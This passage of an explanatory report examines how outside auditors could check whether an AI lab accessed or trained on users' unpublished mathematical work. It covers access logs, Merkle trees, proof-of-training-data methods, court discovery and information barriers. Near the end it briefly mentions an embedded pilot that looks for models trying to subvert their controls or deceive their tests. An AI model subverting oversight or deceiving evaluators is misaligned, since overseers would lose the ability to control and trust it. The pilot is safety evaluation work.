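OpenAI's letter suggests the remedy of narrowing requests by relevance. A lab could run full searches only for people whose dated sessions on the same problem contain an idea that appears in the result but not in the earlier literature. Buckmaster and Alpöge might pass this test. Thom would have to find something in the non-sofic proof that he had worked out only in ChatGPT. The test would exclude most idle requests, but also requests from some people whose ideas the lab had used in a form they couldn't recognise.

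The argument from independent discovery, which Scientific American reports Bubeck made about the Euler proof, has become much stronger in the past year. A system that solves hundreds of open problems will often reach results that other people are close to, without help from those people's chats. Popular AI, which is critical of OpenAI's secrecy, accepts that the evidence no longer supports the idea that AI can only retrieve solutions it has seen.

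A resemblance between a chat and a proof is weak evidence of a leak, and a lab shouldn't have to disprove a leak on that basis alone. But if independent discovery is common, nobody can settle these disputes by comparing the mathematics, so records matter more. Two people who find the same theorem separately can show each other dated notes, and a lab that is confident its model worked alone has a good reason to do something similar.

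### Four strengths of duty

The mildest duty would require a lab to publish its general practices, such as whether it trains on research sessions, how soon material from those sessions can reach a model and whether its research staff can open customers' files. A second version would require the lab to answer a named user. Thom wanted roughly this when, as Notebookcheck reports, he complained that OpenAI had misled him about his own sessions. A third would require the lab to attach a provenance statement to every result. Under a fourth, the lab would show its records only to a third party bound by confidentiality, as Amazon does with its trustee.

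The table shows how much force four of the objections have against each version.

| Objection | General practices | Answer to a named user | Statement with each result | Confidential third party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Limits the detail | Weak against a yes or no | Moderate, since repeated dates reveal a training schedule | Weak if the third party is discreet |
| Other users' privacy | None | Strong if a match may be someone else's text | Moderate if the statement identifies accounts | Moderate, since an outsider may read chats |
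| Tracing | None | Strong for de-identified and derived data | Strong for derived data, weak for cut-off dates | Strong where the lab kept no records |
| Endless demands | None | Strong without a threshold | Weak | Moderate without a threshold |

The other two objections don't defeat any of the four arguments for disclosure, because neither is a reason to withhold the facts. Acceptance of the terms affects whether the lab was allowed to use the data, and the possibility of independent discovery affects what a resemblance proves.

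A duty to disclose general practices is the easiest to defend, but it provides the least information. Buckmaster could have learned from such a disclosure that his sessions were eligible for training, but not whether OpenAI had used them.

Answering a named user is more useful but only helps people who already suspect something. Thom recognised his published theory in the proof and knew whom to email, but a graduate student whose idea went into one of several hundred results might never notice.

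A statement published with each result would reach that student, and the lab would only have to prepare it once, however many people wanted to know. The tracing objection rules out a duty to prove that no user's idea contributed, but not a duty that accepts "we don't know" as an answer.

A confidential checker could look at training methods and near-matches that a lab has good reason not to publish. The public would learn only the conclusion, so the person who asked would have to trust the checker, which would be harder if the lab had chosen and paid for it. Confidential checking also would not help with tracing if the lab never kept the relevant records.

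## Audits of data-access logs and training records

If OpenAI let an outside auditor investigate Buckmaster and Alpöge's complaint, the auditor would depend mostly on records OpenAI made before anyone complained. Some of those records could establish much more than others.

### One complaint from start to finish

An auditor should replace the vague question "Did OpenAI use our work?" with questions that records can answer, such as whether any person or program opened the pair's sessions before September 5, and whether any version of the internal model trained on those sessions or on anything made from them. OpenAI has denied that anyone accessed specific user data "in order to solve this problem", but an auditor should list every access, whatever its purpose, and then ask the reason for each. The question about training also has to cover earlier models, because OpenAI says it had been training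 the internal model since August 28 but has not said whether that training started from scratch or from an existing model already trained on older user data.

Next, the lab has to preserve the access logs, the agents' messages, the checkpoints, the lists of training data and the code that prepared that data. The pair shouldn't delete their own chats either, since OpenAI normally erases a deleted chat within 30 days.

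The pair then list every account they used, including any university or API accounts, and export their chats. Both have to consent. The auditor compares the exports with what the lab has stored and lists session numbers and dates. The audit should exclude Alpöge's Claude sessions, because OpenAI has never had them and doesn't need to see them.

With that list, the auditor can search the log of staff access. The search is most likely to miss access that follows bulk copying. If an engineer copies a million chats into another database, the log may contain a single entry with no session numbers, and people then read the copy in a different system. So the auditor has to trace the copies first. The auditor should also open a dummy session and check that the log records it.

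The auditor should check the agents' permissions first. If the agents ran under credentials that could not open customers' files, and nobody changed those credentials between September 1 and 5, that is better evidence than any search of what the agents wrote. Next, the auditor should check the tool calls, which are the agents' requests to open files, run code or look things up. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes, so the auditor would need a program to search them for the pair's notation and unusual phrases. The auditor would read the staff's prompts in full. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all of these prompts, and the auditor could check that set against the system's own record for missing prompts.

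The training records should give a cut-off date for the user data in each version of the model. If every cut-off fell before the project began, that would rule out training on the pair's sessions. Otherwise the auditor checks whether those sessions were among the chats the lab selected, using records from before it removed the account numbers. The auditor then searches the text of the training sets, first for exact copies and then for passages with a similar meaning.

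For derived data, the auditor follows any links the lab kept between each new example and its source. If the lab kept none, a mathematician with no stake in the dispute could read the practice problems about blowup in fluids, which may be few enough for one person to get through.

| Search | What a match would show | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Staff access log | Who opened a session, when and for what stated reason | Copies stored elsewhere, access that bypassed the log, anything staff heard in conversation |
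| Agents' permissions and tool calls | An agent opened the pair's files | Ideas that came in through a prompt or that the model had already learned |
| Prompts and agents' messages | Wording or an odd step from the drafts reached the agents | The same idea in different terms |
| Training records | A version of the model trained on a session | Text without an account number that the text search also missed |
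| Derived data | The lab made a training example from a session | Examples with no recorded source |

None of these searches covers rumours, so the auditor would also have to interview the staff who launched the effort.

The final report should state how reliably the searches find text that the lab trained on. To measure this, the auditor could take 100 passages that the lab definitely trained on, rewrite them the way the lab rewrites its data, and count how many the search finds. Suppose, for illustration, that it finds 80, and that before the search the auditor put the chance that the lab had trained on the drafts at 10%. If false matches are rare, finding no match would lower that chance to about 2%, which is useful but doesn't rule out that the lab trained on them.

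### Hashes and Merkle trees

An auditor who arrives weeks after a complaint needs assurance that nobody has edited the log. Cryptography can provide this with little computation. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different number, and nobody knows how to construct two files with the same hash.

To protect a log, the lab can include in each entry the hash of the entry before it. Anyone who altered an old entry would then have to recompute every later one to hide the change. The lab could do this on its own servers, so it also has to deposit the latest hash with an outsider, perhaps every hour. The outsider can then detect changes to any entry logged before the latest deposit.

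To check a single entry in a chain, the auditor also has to use every entry after it. A Merkle tree avoids this. The lab hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash remains. It then deposits this last hash, called the root.

In a hash tree of eight records, the lab can prove that record 3 is included by supplying the record and three hashes: the one for record 4, the one for the pair 1–2, and the one for the group 5–8. The auditor hashes record 3, combines the result with each supplied hash in turn, and checks that the final hash equals the root. Each extra hash doubles the number of records the tree can hold. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) explains that a proof for one of *n* training documents takes log₂ *n* of these hashes. A proof for one of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records therefore takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each, and the lab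 doesn't have to reveal any other record.

The lab should also add a random number to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, anyone holding the hash of a short entry, such as a name and a date, could try likely names until one matched.

Proving that a record is absent requires a sorted tree. Suppose the lab orders the training documents by their hashes, and the hash of Buckmaster's draft begins 3f9c. The lab shows two neighbouring entries, beginning 3f91 and 3fa7. The draft would have to fall between them, so it isn't in the tree. For about a million documents, the proof requires at most 40 hashes, 20 for each neighbour. Somebody also has to check that the whole tree is in order, because otherwise the lab could have put the draft elsewhere in it.

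Such a proof covers only exact copies. If the lab replaced "let ε > 0" with "let epsilon be positive", the document has a new hash, and the lab can truthfully report that the old one is absent. The same happens if the lab and the auditor split a long session at different points. A practice problem based on the draft also has an unrelated hash. To catch derived examples, the lab has to store the source session's hash in each example when it creates it, so that the auditor can search for that hash.

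A Merkle tree also can't show that a record was true or complete when it was logged. If someone opened a session through a route that the log didn't cover, the tree would preserve a log that omits that access.

### Proofs of training data

A lab could keep accurate hashes of one dataset and train its model on another. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) coined the term "proof of training data" for a procedure that addresses this problem by letting a lab convince an auditor that particular data produced a particular model. The lab gives the auditor a transcript that includes the data, the training code and a series of checkpoints.

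The auditor can then repeat the training between two checkpoints and see whether the result is nearly the same. This takes so much compute that it is practical only for a few segments. Another check takes less compute and uses the fact that a model does unusually well, for a while, on text it has just trained on. If the lab claims that certain documents went in between the ninth and tenth checkpoints, the model's loss on them should fall at the tenth and then drift back up, a pattern that made-up checkpoints don't have.

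Choi and colleagues also derive the random seed for training from a hash of the dataset. The seed determines the model's starting parameters and the order of the data, so changing one bit of one document would scramble the order. That makes it very hard for a lab to later invent a different dataset that fits the same checkpoints.

Choi and colleagues tested their method mainly on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, in a training run divided into 18 segments. When they secretly added data to one segment, the loss check missed it, because an auditor doesn't know which undeclared texts to try. But the parameters moved suspiciously far in that segment, and repeating the training confirmed the problem. The smallest addition they tested was 5% of a segment, or about 0.3% of the whole run. A year of someone's drafts might come to a million tokens, which is one ten-millionth of a run of 10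 trillion. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions and so can't yet detect copyright violations.

An auditor with a specific complaint is in a better position because they know which drafts to test. The lab could measure the internal model's loss on those drafts at every saved checkpoint. A sudden drop between two checkpoints, without a similar drop for comparable mathematics, would suggest that the model was trained on the drafts in that interval. The auditor could also have the lab repeat that segment of training without the drafts, which would provide the comparison that Zhang and colleagues say outsiders lack. This would take far less compute than retraining the whole model. Nobody seems to have tried this on a frontier model, and the signal from a single text could be too noisy to interpret.

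The protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of the data during training, so it couldn't establish whether a lab had used someone's lemma as a training problem.

Later researchers have tried to reduce either the resources or the trust that verification requires. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a way to control small rounding differences between chips, so that an auditor who repeats the training can get matching results. But the auditor must receive the model's parameters, and everyone must trust the auditor. In *OVIG* (2026), the lab uses the roots of Merkle trees to commit to the starting model and the data before training begins, and a random draw later determines which segments of training it must reveal.

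*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a program that runs alongside training and writes a signed record of every step. Each entry contains fingerprints of the data and of the model's parameters before and after the step. The program replays a random selection of steps to check that the declared data produces the declared change. An auditor can then check whether a given sample went into training, or confirm that it didn't.

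Replays are better at catching widespread cheating than a single false step. If the program replayed 1% of steps, for example, it would have a 1% chance of catching one false step but a 63% chance of catching at least one out of 100. A 30-page draft fits comfortably into one step, so replays could miss it. Liu and Sharma also have to assume that the lab can't forge or alter the signing program, even though the program runs on the lab's own machines. The system can't help with existing models because a lab has to use it from the start of training.

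Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs, could in principle remove much of the need for trust. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a design called ZkAudit has a lab commit to its data and model, prove that it trained the model on that data, and later answer auditors' questions about both. *ZKPROV* (2025) describes a way to prove that a model was trained on a particular authorised dataset without revealing the dataset. That would suit a hospital that has to show where its model came from, but Buckmaster needs a proof about data that the lab left out.

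Proving every step of training is extremely slow, so *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) covers only the finished model. The lab commits to the model, the auditor picks some texts, and the lab proves the model's loss on them. This would let an auditor measure an internal model's loss on a draft without access to the model. The loss doesn't directly show how the lab trained the model, so the usual difficulties with membership inference remain. The lab also sees the auditor's texts, which would be a problem for any draft it doesn't already have.

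| Method | Reported cost | Largest test or example |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues' cheaper checks | 1.3% of the training computation, plus any segments the auditor repeats | Training run of a 124-million-parameter model; also checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model |
| Liu and Sharma's signed record | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | 2 billion parameters |
| Kaizen, a zero-knowledge proof of each step, as Liang and colleagues report it | About 15 minutes per step | A small image-recognition network |
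| Liang and colleagues' proof about a finished model | 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, 131 seconds for 13 billion, covering the main operations | 13 billion parameters |

Proving the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run at Kaizen's speed would take about 188 days, even if a step were no harder to prove for a language model than for the image network. A signed record looks much more realistic for a frontier lab, although adding 19% to a very large training run is a lot of extra time for the ability to answer complaints.

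### What courts have made OpenAI open

Outsiders have already searched OpenAI's training data, because judges in copyright cases can order a company to let its opponents inspect evidence. In a case brought by book authors, the two sides agreed in 2024 that the authors' experts could examine the data at OpenAI's offices, on a secured computer with no internet access. The experts had to sign confidentiality agreements and leave recording devices outside. They could take notes but not copy training data into them.

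The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023. It and the Daily News searched OpenAI's training data on virtual machines that the company had set up for them. In November 2024 their lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased the search results on one machine after the searches had already taken more than 150 hours. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the folder structure or file names. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was intentional, and OpenAI blamed a change that the newspapers had asked for. An auditor could reduce this risk by storing results where the lab's staff can't change them.

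The newspapers also wanted ChatGPT conversations, to see how often the chatbot reproduced their articles. In May 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats users had erased. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises to people who had nothing to do with the case. The duty to keep new logs ended that September. A complaint like Buckmaster's would need a similar hold on only two people's accounts.

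*OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the newspapers first asked for a sample of 120 million conversations and OpenAI negotiated this down to 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations. Judge Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million in November 2025, and the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in January 2026. The judges relied on safeguards that included the sample's small size relative to what OpenAI held, the removal of identifying details by OpenAI before it handed the conversations over, and a protective order restricting who could see them and how they could be used.

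Those safeguards would work poorly for an individual complaint. A random sample can estimate how often something happens across all users, but it would probably miss a particular conversation. If OpenAI held 20 billion conversations, any one of Thom's chats would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the sample, and nobody could search for his name after OpenAI had removed it. De-identification also caused trouble in the newspapers' case. Сизов reports that OpenAI delivered the sample in December with so many redactions that the court called it unusable.

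On July 9, 2026, the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI for hiding and destroying evidence. ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) reports their claim that an employee's testimony contradicted OpenAI's statements about its ability to search its data. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* adds that they accuse the company of concealing its search tools for two years. According to Сизов, OpenAI had argued that it couldn't search its own training data and that searching its chats would be burdensome, but the newspapers say an engineer testified in April that the company had already searched the training data for copyrighted journalism and had about 78 million anonymised chats for internal use.

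OpenAI rejects the newspapers' allegations, citing the protection of its users and its fair-use defence (24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026)). If the newspapers are right about the tools, an outsider should check any lab's claim that it can't search for somebody's text. A copied news article would still be easier to find than a borrowed proof strategy.

*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the copyright question itself was still undecided in early November, when publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were waiting for a summary judgment ruling. Few mathematicians could litigate for almost three years, as well-funded newspapers have. They would also need a legal claim strong enough to get as far as the evidence, and copyright doesn't protect the idea for a proof.

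### When the complainant works for a rival

Alpöge's job makes an audit at OpenAI harder to arrange. The training records would show Anthropic which data OpenAI considers valuable and how it prepares that data. If an auditor asked the pair to explain their method to OpenAI, they would also be giving their unpublished ideas to a competitor. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* suggests that a customer could have two competing providers audit each other. That might work for a small company that rents its computing, but OpenAI is not going to give Anthropic its model.

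Courts have long dealt with this kind of conflict. When competitors sue each other, a judge can restrict sensitive documents to lawyers at independent firms and to experts whom the other side has had a chance to object to. The receiving company's own staff, including its in-house lawyers, don't see them. Under the same rule, neither Alpöge nor anyone else at Anthropic would see OpenAI's records. Buckmaster shouldn't see them either, since he works with Alpöge and would be unlikely to forget what he had read.

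The disadvantage is that the two people most likely to recognise their idea in a practice problem would not be present. A neutral mathematician could take their place and compare the drafts with OpenAI's data. This person would have to know the subject well but not be working on the same problem or consulting for either lab, and a small field may have only a few such people. They would also have to avoid working on the problem for some time afterwards.

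The pair would then receive a short report answering each question "yes", "no" or "can't tell", perhaps with a date. Even short answers can leak information if there are enough of them. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish between more than a million possibilities, so a rival allowed unlimited questions could work out much of what is in a lab's training data. The auditor should accept only questions about the complainants' own sessions and finalize the list before the search begins.

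Competition law also limits what labs can share. In both the United States and the European Union, competitors can face legal trouble for exchanging sensitive information about their plans. An audit is unlikely to cause difficulties if only an independent auditor receives the raw records and the report covers past events. The report should leave out future training dates, release plans and the problems a lab intends to work on next. A settlement in which two labs agreed who would work on which theorem would be much riskier.

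The lab should probably pay for the audit, because it holds the records and most academics couldn't afford to. But an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Labs could instead pay into a common fund and let an academic body appoint the auditor, with each side able to object to a candidate. The trustee who monitors Amazon's commitments shows that a company can work with an outside monitor who reports to someone else.

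Labs could not afford a full audit for everyone who asks, so they could audit in stages. Any user could automatically find out whether their account was eligible for training and whether their sessions came before the cut-off date. If a user has dated sessions on the same problem as the lab, the lab could search the access log. The expensive steps, text searches and review by a neutral mathematician, would be for people who can point to an unpublished idea of their own in the lab's result. A lab could also start an audit before publishing, once it learns that a customer is close to the same theorem.

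Complaints should go to someone outside the research team. Buckmaster took his questions to the people who were about to announce the rival proof. According to Axios, he alleges that when he threatened to make the exchanges public, Bubeck answered, "Why would you ruin your career?" OpenAI has denied his allegations, and only the people in the conversation know its tone. A graduate student in Buckmaster's position might well have stopped asking.

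### Walls between product data and research

Banks that advise on a merger keep the details from their own traders. They separate the files and the people, and a compliance department monitors who crosses between them. A lab could have the same kind of wall between its customers' stored sessions and the staff who use its models to do mathematics. Researchers' accounts, and the agents they launch, would have no permission to open customers' files. A privacy team that doesn't publish mathematical research would have to approve any exception.

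Unlike banks, AI labs train models on some of their customers' data, and a trained model carries what it learned across an information barrier. The barrier therefore works for run-time access but not for training, unless the lab also excludes research sessions from its training sets or waits long enough for the researchers to publish before using them. A one-year delay would have covered most of Buckmaster and Alpöge's project.

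The simplest way for an auditor to check that researchers can't open customers' sessions is to ask one to try with a dummy customer's session. The system should refuse and log the refusal. The auditor should also list every account and program that can read customers' files, then find out why each one needs that access. Old permissions are a common weakness because people change teams and nobody remembers to remove their access.

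To test whether unpublished work reaches a model through training, the auditor could set up two dummy accounts, one that allows training and one that has opted out, and enter similar made-up mathematics in each, with a different marker in each version. A few months later, the auditor would search the lab's training sets and research folders for both markers. The opted-out account's marker should not appear. If the other marker is also missing, the auditor has learned little, because the search may be broken or the lab may not have selected that session. Several accounts of each kind would help.

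These tests should be unannounced, since a lab could prepare for an announced one. They can't stop a researcher from hearing over lunch that a customer has nearly solved something. Banks handle this partly with restricted lists, which name companies that their traders temporarily may not trade in. A lab could similarly avoid assigning agents to a problem when its staff have learned confidential details of a customer's work on it. That would be a real sacrifice, and the rule would have to cover only confidential details. Otherwise anyone could keep a lab from working on a famous problem by mentioning that they were working on it.

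### Certifications and embedded assessors

OpenAI and Anthropic already pay outside auditors to examine their security. The usual result is a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm assesses a company's controls against a standard set of criteria. For the more demanding Type 2 report, the firm tests whether the controls worked over several months. Companies can also get certified under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security.

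These reviews could help a complaint audit, because an auditor who knows the access log has been reliable can start the search sooner. But they don't replace one, because the company decides which products the review covers, and the auditor tests a sample of controls without looking for any particular user's chats. A lab could easily pass while training on every session its terms allow, since that wouldn't break any rule the auditor checks.

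Proposals for auditing frontier labs go deeper, but they are mostly about danger. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for rigorous outside checks of developers' safety and security claims, with secure access to non-public information. The audits would include models used only inside a lab, as the Navier–Stokes model was. The proposal has four levels of assurance and recommends the lowest as a baseline for frontier AI. Fortune (2026), reporting on the launch of AVERI, the organisation behind the plan, compares that level to the limited outside testing that labs already use. The audits would also cover information security, so an auditor might examine who can open customers' files. The plan doesn't include tracing the origin of a theorem, although the same access would make that possible.

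The closest thing to such an audit that a lab has accepted is a pilot that OpenAI announced on November 16, 2026. The four organisations involved are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (Dobler, 2026, *OpenAI holt vier unabhängige Prüfer ins eigene Haus*). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside the company, looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour.

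Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access after Anthropic had promised the same kind of access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot falls short of the pledge.

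Still, many of the procedures a complaint audit would need already exist. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for a secure on-site workplace, discussions with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Apollo Research also obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Any auditor of a private complaint should ask for the same right, because a clean result means little if readers can't find out what the auditor was allowed to see.

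Apollo Research's and Transluce's assignments don't include checking whether OpenAI opened or trained on a particular customer's work. No lab has publicly agreed to such an audit, including Anthropic, whose systems hold the other half of Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts.
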